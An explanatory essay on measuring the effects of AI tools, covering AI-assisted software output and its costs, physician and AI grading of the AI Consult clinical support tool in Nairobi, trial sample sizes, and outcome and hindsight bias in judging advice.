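When managers turn a number into a target, people can reach it without doing anything more useful, for example by splitting one pull request into two. The researchers looked for such splitting and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that added features or fixed bugs also rose faster than the total, so the increase was not mainly routine maintenance. But bug fixes are ambiguous evidence of benefit, because developers may have been fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, and the researchers lacked the data to tell. They also classified pull requests partly by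 title, and AI tools write titles more uniformly than people do, so the tools may have affected the classification.

The records provide two rough checks on quality, and He and colleagues consider both stable. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers merge into the project, fell from 91% to 85%. That drop is small, but it means the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly, but only because pull requests increased more than reverts did. At the usage levels of April 2026, developers made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

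A stable merge rate also means less if reviewers have become less strict. As the load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. A merge in those cases may show only that the author was happy with the code. Faults that cause trouble a year later would not show up in either rate.

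Counts of pull requests also leave out the cost of producing them. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Spending on AI per pull request rose more than tenfold. The extra output may well have justified the expense, but the company would need to know the output's value to tell.

### From code to releases and downloads

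Programmers write code for people to use, but counting pull requests doesn't measure whether anyone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, through to the release of finished software. They then looked at how much people used new apps.

Like METR, the researchers had trouble finding people who worked without AI. Developers who show no public sign of using it may still be using it privately. They therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when these tools were less common. The estimate could also reflect other differences between the two years, or people adopting a new tool just as they are about to get busy. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. They found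 no lasting effect from a paid GitHub subscription, but a lasting 23% increase in commits (the sets of changes that developers save as they work) after people adopted Docker, a tool that may itself make developers more productive. The estimated effects of AI are much larger than those of either product at every stage from lines of code to releases.

The table shows developers' output in the sixth and seventh months after they adopted AI, as a multiple of what it would have been without AI. The figures combine the effects of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own.

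| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of software) | 1.3 |

A researcher could report that AI increases output by 1,630%, 180% or 30%, depending on which row they use. All three figures come from counts in the same log and don't depend on anyone's opinion.

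The percentages are also averages across developers, and the least active developers gained the most. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. The figure for releases comes from a much smaller group, because Demirer and colleagues had to leave out everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting AI. Some of the drop between the first row and the last may therefore be due to differences in which developers were included.

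Their explanation for the drop is that people have to do some of the work at each stage. Somebody must check the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready, and AI has speeded up these jobs less than it has speeded up writing. If one stage produces A times as much and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, their model gives:

increase at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

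Here θ is how much the next stage depends on the material it receives, and σ is how easily more of that material can substitute for human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so ρ is −3. Doubling the amount of code then multiplies output at the next stage by 1.43, and at the stage after that by 1.25. Even an unlimited supply of code would multiply output at the next stage by only 1.59. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they fitted it to data on the earliest tools. With newer agents, the numbers of files, commits and pull requests exceeded the model's predictions, probably because these agents also help with the later stages.

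In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) analysed 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI had raised quarterly output by only 3.6% when it was writing about 29% of a common type of code in the United States. This seems to be an average over all developers, including those who hardly used AI, whereas Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect on people who adopted particular tools. The gap between 3.6% and 180% is a reason to check whose output each study counted before comparing them.

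App store data give some idea of whether people use the new software. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. Demirer and colleagues estimated the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, using ratings for Apple and downloads for Chrome and Android. The totals were roughly stable for Apple and Android and continued an earlier decline for Chrome. The share of new apps in Apple's store that received fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

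Demirer and colleagues conclude that large gains in coding have only partly carried through to software that people use. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them. Reaching an audience takes time, and people don't spend more hours on their phones when there are more apps.

They also argue that the figures rule out the main ways the new apps could have benefited consumers. That seems too strong, because downloads show how many people tried an app but are weak evidence of what it was worth to them. An app that organises rehearsals for one choir might have nine users and no ratings, yet save each user an hour a week. A game with a million downloads might leave most of its players regretting the time they spent on it. App stores also miss software that companies build for themselves or sell directly to other businesses. Any benefit from that software is more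 likely to appear in sales, or in the pay and hours recorded in official registers. The company that doubled its pull requests sells an online service to businesses, so a count of app downloads would probably have missed nearly all of its extra work.

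## Physicians grading AI-assisted care in Nairobi clinics

An expert who reads a piece of work can judge whether it was good, which a count of pull requests or downloads doesn't show. This makes expert grading a natural measure in professions that keep detailed records, such as medicine. Clinicians write down what they found, what they think is wrong and what they prescribed, so another physician can check the case later.

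In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) used this method at Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Patients mostly see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as she completes each part of the patient's record. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to follow the advice.

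From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, in a way equivalent to random assignment. The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, but its two groups add up to 39,579 visits. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool and engineers fixed its slow responses.

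Penda assigned clinicians rather than patients to work with or without the tool, which mattered because clinicians learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which one of the tool's first responses was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings. It stayed between 45% and 50% among the others, for whom the tool ran silently. If Penda had assigned patients instead, clinicians would have worked both with and without the tool and carried that learning over to the patients they saw without it.

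### What the graders saw

Korom and colleagues gave a random sample of 5,666 visits to 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya. OpenAI, which funded the study and helped analyse it, selected the physicians.

For each visit, the grader saw the patient's age, sex and vital signs, the clinician's notes, any test results, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The graders knew what resources the clinics had, but not that the study involved an AI tool. They didn't learn whether the patient recovered, so the outcome couldn't influence their scores. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

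Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of the visits, bringing the total to 7,053 gradings. If each grading took ten minutes, the panel spent nearly 1,200 hours. Expert grading is therefore slower and more expensive than scoring purchases by formula, but it doesn't require waiting for the patient to get better.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders will agree on some cases by luck, so the share of cases on which they agree overstates how reliable they are. If two physicians reviewed the same 100 visits and each marked 30 at random as containing errors, they would still agree on 58 visits on average.

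| | Second physician: error | Second physician: no error |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: error | 14 | 16 |
| First physician: no error | 16 | 54 |

They agree on 14 + 54 = 68 visits. But if each had picked 30 visits at random, they would have agreed on about 58: 9 that both picked (0.3 × 0.3) and 49 that neither did (0.7 × 0.7). Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

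kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.68 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The Nairobi graders' kappa was 0.26 for errors in history-taking, 0.29 for tests, 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, even though they had training, office hours and an agreed example of every score. By convention, these values indicate "fair" agreement. The treatment kappa means that two physicians agreed in roughly 61% of visits on whether there was an error, when chance would have given about 50%.

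Korom and colleagues also report that pairs of scores fell within one point of each other in 66% to 78% of cases. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

Random disagreement of this kind usually makes a real benefit look smaller. Suppose graders catch 70% of true errors and wrongly flag 20% of sound visits. If a tool cuts true errors from 40% of visits to 30%, the graders will report a fall from 40% to 35%, which is half the real improvement. The low kappa is therefore a reason to distrust the verdict on any single visit, but not by itself a reason to doubt that care improved on average.

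### Grades, approval and recovery

The table compares the grades with what patients reported when Penda called them eight days after the visit. Negative changes favour AI Consult, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

| Measure | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, graded by physicians | 35% | 29% | −16% (−24% to −7%) |
| Treatment errors, graded by physicians | 57% | 49% | −13% (−18% to −7%) |
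| Diagnostic errors, graded by GPT-4.1 | – | – | −19% (−23% to −16%) |
| Treatment errors, graded by GPT-4.1 | – | – | −22% (−24% to −19%) |
| Patients not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% | −12% (−28% to +8%) |

(The physicians' error rates follow from the published relative reductions and the number of visits per error avoided. The last interval is an estimate from the published intervals for each group.)

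Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with AI Consult answered a survey about it. All 36 said that it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Clinicians also gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, though they rated only one in eight. When everyone says that a tool helps, their answers can't show whether it prevents errors in 5% of visits or 50%.

The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered a phone call a week later said they felt better. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever the clinician did, so asking patients how they feel won't reveal most errors.

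Other patient measures can even make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues checked how often patients went on to seek care outside Penda. Patients who received inappropriate medicine did this less often (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Some of them had presumably wanted an antibiotic and got one. A study that counted outside visits as failures could therefore have favored bad prescribing.

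### How many patients a study needs

The difference between 4.3% and 3.8% was not statistically significant (p = 0.234), but the relative reduction of 12% is almost the same as the reduction in treatment errors. The study had too few answers from patients to distinguish an improvement as large as the one the graders found from no improvement.

The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of patients needed in each group:

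n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of patients who don't feel better in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 provides 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. With the Nairobi figures:

n = 7.84 × (0.0412 + 0.0366) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 24,400

The width of the published intervals suggests that only about 4,500 patients in each group answered the question. A study of that size has roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference this large. To have the same chance of detecting a difference half as large, it would need roughly four times as many patients.

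Even 24,400 is too few, because it treats patients as unrelated. Patients of the same clinician share her habits and mistakes, so each extra one adds less information than a patient of somebody new. Researchers multiply n by the design effect to allow for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The planners of a later trial at Penda assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of only 0.0056. But this tiny correlation sets a limit. Fifty clinicians, however many patients they see, can't provide more information than 50 ÷ 0.0056, or about 8,900, unrelated patients would. If the assumption is right, matching 24,400 unrelated patients would take around 140 clinicians in each group at the very least. The whole of Korom and colleagues' study had 106.

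### Better care or better notes?

The graders read clinicians' notes and never met the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to improve their notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without.

Suppose that graders catch 70% of true errors and wrongly flag 20% of sound visits, as in the earlier example, but the tool prevents no errors, so 40% of visits in both groups contain one. If the tool leads clinicians to explain their decisions more fully, and graders who can see the reasons wrongly flag only 12% of sound visits, they will report the same fall from 40% to 35% as when the tool prevented a quarter of all errors. Hiding which group a visit came from doesn't solve this, because the graders react to the notes themselves.

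Several details suggest that this happened to some degree. The largest improvement by far was in history-taking, where physicians found 32% fewer errors. A clinician who asks how long a child has been coughing but doesn't write down the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. The graders also counted it as a fault if a diagnosis was too specific for the documentation to support, which a clinician can fix by documenting more.

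Penda's managers also pushed clinicians to clear the tool's red warnings. They tracked how often each clinician ended a visit with a red warning still active, and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of such visits fell to 20%, compared with 40% for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. A clinician might clear a warning by changing the treatment or just by adding a missing detail.

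The improvement can't all come from better wording in the records. Graders found the wrong medicines less often in visits with AI Consult, and a prescription is an action as well as a line in a record. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. The extra time may have gone partly into examining patients and partly into typing. A fuller record may also help the next clinician who sees the patient, so higher grades for fuller records may partly reflect a real benefit.

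One way to judge care separately from the notes is to use graders who see the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients and judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions as a check, and academic physicians later graded some of the notes, as the Nairobi panel had done.

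If people who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who examined the patients did not, that would suggest that the notes had improved more than the care. The design also provides an assisted and an unassisted plan for the same patient, although a worker who expects feedback may put less effort into the first draft. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and reported high satisfaction with the advice, which shows that the model influenced them but not that the changes were improvements.

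### Who does the grading

Graders can reach very different conclusions about the same tool. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from AI Consult's first version and judged none of the advice unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before Penda introduced the second version. They found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases would find about eight. The two panels may have defined harm differently or seen different kinds of cases, but Penda's staff also had a stake in the tool they were checking.

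AI models are much cheaper graders than physicians. Korom and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, the same instructions as the physicians so that the models could grade every visit rather than a sample. The models agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. On history-taking, for example, GPT-4.1's score was within one point of the physician's 87% of the time, while two physicians' scores were that close 78% of the time.

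The benefits were also larger in the models' ratings than in the physicians'. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult and o3's showed 19% fewer, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. For history-taking, the reduction was 46% in both models' ratings and 32% in the physicians'.

The models may be more consistent graders. Random mistakes shrink a measured difference, so making fewer of them would produce a larger and more accurate result. But GPT-4o had already checked the notes during the visit, and clinicians had revised them until it flagged fewer problems. Another OpenAI model may flag many of the same problems. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility and relate it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it.

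They suggest that researchers could use AI graders at scale after checking them against physicians on a subset of cases. This check would catch a model that grades erratically, but not a preference for thorough-looking notes that the model and the physicians share. Researchers could at least grade with a model from a different developer, and test it on pairs of notes that describe the same care in different amounts of detail.

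### A trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, of whom 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the design or analysis.

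The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, and death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They kept calling patients they couldn't reach and lost contact with only about 1%, whereas 61% of patients in the first study hadn't responded to the follow-up call. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event from a summary that didn't show whether the clinician had the tool. They still relied on expert judgment, but they based it on what happened to patients as well as on clinic records.

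Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison mixes differences between clinics with the effect of the tool.

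NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is a decrease in the adjusted odds. Slightly more patients in the AI group had a bad outcome, but a reader could easily assume that fewer did.

Six Kenyan family physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 of the visits. The odds of a better grade were about 70% higher with AI Consult for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the thoroughness of the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as an improvement in decisions. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have graded some sentences written by GPT-4o.

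Measures of what clinicians did changed much less. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics for fever, in inappropriate prescriptions for malaria, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons are small, and the one for fever covers only 315 patients. The only sign of a change in behaviour was that spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, after adjustment, while the model cost $0.04 per patient. Better notes can't lower spending on antibiotics, so this result suggests that clinicians prescribed differently. But Agweyu and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial and compared several categories of medicine, so the difference could be due to chance.

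The 826 patients who answered a same-day satisfaction survey gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both groups. They never saw the tool, so it could have affected their ratings only by changing how the clinician behaved.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which requires about 2,300 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues estimate a smaller effect of about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. Detecting a reduction of that size, from 2% to 1.5%, requires about 10,800 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. In the trial's simulations, detecting a difference in deaths and hospital admissions alone also required more than 100,000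 people.

This outcome could miss some benefits even in a larger trial. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the warning. He might well have got over his cold within 14 days, and the visit would then have counted as a success in the trial. A physician grading the notes might have noticed the fast pulse and marked the missed examination as an error.

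### Grading advice without a patient

In Nairobi, graders could check a diagnosis against test results and vital signs that the tool hadn't written. Experts who grade advice on its own have much less to check it against. In *When AI Gives Advice*, raters compared answers to 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they saw the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment and answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others who give advice at work. The researchers call them experts but concede that the term is loose.

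Both models ranked above the top-voted comments, and their lead grew when raters considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat GPT-5, then the newer and more capable model, on every quality except sycophancy. The researchers removed the labels, but raters found the AI answers easier to recognise as AI and preferred them anyway. A rater's opinion of AI may therefore still affect the score when answers are unlabelled.

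A second study suggests that presentation accounts for part of the preference. The researchers had a language model find and fix gaps in people's comments with as few changes as possible, and the edited comments ranked first for overall effectiveness. The edits may have added useful substance, but not knowledge of the person who had asked, because the model's only information about that person was the post. An assistant that writes the whole text under review has more influence over the grade than AI Consult had, because nobody examines the person or runs a test.

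The people who receive AI-assisted text may not share the experts' preference for it. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) gave teaching assistants on a machine-learning course AI drafts of feedback for a random subset of student answers. Expert evaluators generally preferred the feedback written with AI because it was more specific, but the students found it no more useful (a difference in ratings of −0.01, with a standard error of 0.06). The students may have overlooked a benefit, as the physics students did when they underestimated how much they had learned, or specific comments may impress experienced markers more than they help learners. Deciding between these explanations would require a later test of the students' work.

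## Experiments on judging advice by how things turned out

The physicians who graded clinic notes in Nairobi never learned whether the patients recovered. If they had known, they would probably have graded equally good care differently depending on the outcome.

Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the person making it could have known at the time. Suppose an assistant tells a traveller that 90 minutes is long enough to change planes at an airport where nine in ten passengers with that much time catch their flights. If a storm delays her and she misses her flight, the advice was no worse than if she had caught it. People who rate the advice lower because she missed the flight show outcome bias.

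### An operation and a roulette wheel

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments on whether people judge decisions by their outcomes. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One case described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with instructions to judge the thinking behind it.

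The decision to operate looks defensible whether the man lived or died. If patients who survive the operation live to 70 on average, it offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 years of pain without it. But the students' average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Over all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The effect might have been larger if each student hadn't seen both versions, because many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

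A death might be evidence that the physician overlooked something about the patient or was a clumsy surgeon. Baron and Hershey ruled out these explanations for the gap in later experiments. They told 29 students that other staff would operate and that the physician knew nothing more than the students did. The gap shrank to 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30 but didn't disappear. These students also predicted that physicians whose patients did badly would be less competent in future.

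Another experiment used gambles, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. A man could take a sure $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. People rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on the same 60-point scale when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The wheel's result affected ratings even when he turned the gamble down. People rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

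Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They found some support for this, but not in every kind of case, so it can explain only part of the effect.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. The table shows the average ratings in both studies, on a scale from −3 to 3.

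| Who decided on surgery | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The 2023 differences are 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. The effect also appears beyond this one story. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports an effect of 0.73 standard deviations among 409 people.

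Participants in the two studies differed on whether results should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first group of students. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet all four had rated successes higher. In the replication, most people said they should take the result into account, and only 44 clearly disagreed. Those 44 still rated successes 0.75 points higher, although an estimate from so few people is imprecise.

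Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants were therefore following a principle they endorsed, at least when asked afterwards. This is a problem for hindsight ratings, because a researcher may want to know whether the advice was good, while the user is sincerely reporting whether things went well.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing a result can also make it seem more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The traveller who misses her flight shows hindsight bias if she says, "Anyone could see that 90 minutes was too short." If she says, "Nine in ten people make that connection, but it was bad advice," she shows outcome bias.

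The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible endings. Those who weren't told the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Other groups were told that the Gurkas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and each ending seemed more likely to those told it had happened. Over 24 such comparisons, the average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

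Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. These mixed results are a reason to be cautious about the size of the bias, and perhaps about which kinds of story produce it.

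Outcome bias doesn't seem to be simply a consequence of hindsight bias, which can make a decision look worse because its bad result now seems to have been likely. In the roulette wheel experiment, everybody knew the odds, and the ratings still changed with the outcome. *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, also describes the two effects as independent. In ordinary life, both can lower the same rating.

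### Errors by people and errors by machines

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin asked 160 undergraduates to forecast schedules for hospital rooms, an unfamiliar task, with advice from either "an advanced computer system" or a human specialist. Halfway through 14 rounds, the adviser gave bad advice. According to Quartz, the students had trusted both advisers equally at first, but after the error many ignored the computer's advice. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) describes a similar finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) that people who saw a human and an algorithm make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly.

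Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, propose that people expect AI to perform consistently and are frustrated when it doesn't. Some of this reaction may be reasonable. A specialist who misreads a schedule on a bad day may read the next one correctly, whereas a fixed program given the same schedule will misread it every time. One error can therefore be stronger evidence about a program than about a person. This reasoning doesn't apply to errors caused by bad luck, which is no more likely to recur for a machine than for a person.

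In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) had participants read about a policing decision made by an officer or an algorithm, after which crime either fell or stayed the same. Participants considered the decision less appropriate when the algorithm had made it, and fairer when crime fell. The researchers had predicted that success would affect judgments of the algorithm more than judgments of the officer, but they found no sign that it did.

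People thus seem to drop a machine adviser faster than a human one after a mistake, but it isn't clear that they generally hold a bad result against a machine more than against a person. Dropping an adviser is also different from blaming it. Someone might stop using a program because a better source is easy to find, and keep consulting a colleague out of politeness.

All of these experiments on decisions and advice used algorithms or computer systems from before ChatGPT. People may react differently to a chatbot that apologises and explains itself, so these experiments don't show how large the penalty would be for today's assistants.

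### The weight of a single result

Results do carry information, however, and an evaluator who ignores them also makes a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and a bad result is then fair evidence that something was wrong with the decision. Results matter even more when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge. In the invented television shop, for instance, only the result or the feature list could expose a false claim.

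How much one result should change a judgment depends on how much more often sound advice succeeds than poor advice. Suppose sound advice succeeds 90% of the time and poor advice 80%, and before seeing any results, an evaluator thinks an adviser is equally likely to be giving either kind. Bayes' rule says how to update:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if sound ÷ chance of the result if poor)

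If advice is equally likely to be sound or poor, and failure follows sound advice 10% of the time and poor advice 20% of the time, then a failure raises the probability that the advice was poor from 50% to 67%. A success raises the probability that it was sound from 50% to only 53%.

A failure is stronger evidence than a success because failures are rarer, and it takes about six successes to offset one failure. But even after a failure, there is a one in three chance that the advice was sound. An evaluator who rejected every adviser after one failure and approved all the others would be right only 55% of the time.

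If the adviser's advice is always of the same kind and the cases don't affect one another, the factors multiply.

| Results | Probability that the advice is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 failure | 33% |
| 1 success | 53% |
| 9 successes, 1 failure | 59% |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 39% |
| 90 successes, 10 failures | 98% |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 1% |

Ten cases are still weak evidence, even when they match the expected rate exactly. An evaluator who always picked the more probable kind would be right about 68% of the time after ten cases and 92% after a hundred, compared with 50% for one who ignored the results.

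Some failures are far more informative than this. Sound advice about a published rule almost never fails, so when the airline turned Maxim's family away, that was nearly enough to show that ChatGPT's answer was wrong. A missed connection in a storm is very weak evidence of bad advice, because it can easily happen even when the advice is sound. The general question is how often advice of that quality would have led to that result.

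People don't seem to weigh results in this way. In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate placing a bet for both of them. The classmate drew from one of two decks, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown proportion of red cards. In two of the four versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, then switched to the ordinary one.

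Here the first result was informative. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, one red card raises the chance of another from the mystery deck to about two in three, and a black card lowers the chance of red to about one in three. Switching to an even chance was therefore a mistake after a win and the right move after a loss. But of the 29 students who read that the classmate had switched after a win and won again, 13 became more willing to let her choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that she had switched after a loss and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

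### Hiding results, keeping records and counting cases

Knowing the result can sway graders even when they are told to ignore it. Fischhoff asked a second group of students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and they still rated the known ending 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. Without the instruction, the difference was 10.8 points. According to *I knew it all along*, the bias persisted in a later experiment even when people were warned about it. Graders should therefore not see the result, as in Nairobi.

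Hiding the result only works when the graders are outsiders, since a traveller who missed her plane already knows what happened. It also discards any useful information in the result, and graders may still favour advice that merely reads well. A sensible compromise is to have graders record a score first, then show them the result and ask whether it points to a fact that the adviser could have known. They can then correct a real oversight, and the first score is kept for comparison. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias after thinking about what the decision-makers had intended, so it may also help to ask graders to write down the reasons for the advice before they see the result.

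Baron and Hershey recommend that when a decision turns out badly, people re-examine it from the point of view of the person who made it. That requires a record of what was known at the time. A chat transcript provides part of this record, but it won't contain the airport's web page as it stood that day, or what the traveller knew and didn't type, so researchers would have to save or ask for those. They should also collect the user's own forecast before the outcome is known, as METR did with its developers, because the Nixon study suggests that people won't recall it accurately later.

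An assistant can make its advice easier to judge by stating the probability that it will work out. If it gives each of 100 flight connections a 90% chance of success, about 90 should succeed. One missed flight is almost no evidence against a 90% forecast, but 30 out of 100 would show that the assistant was overconfident.

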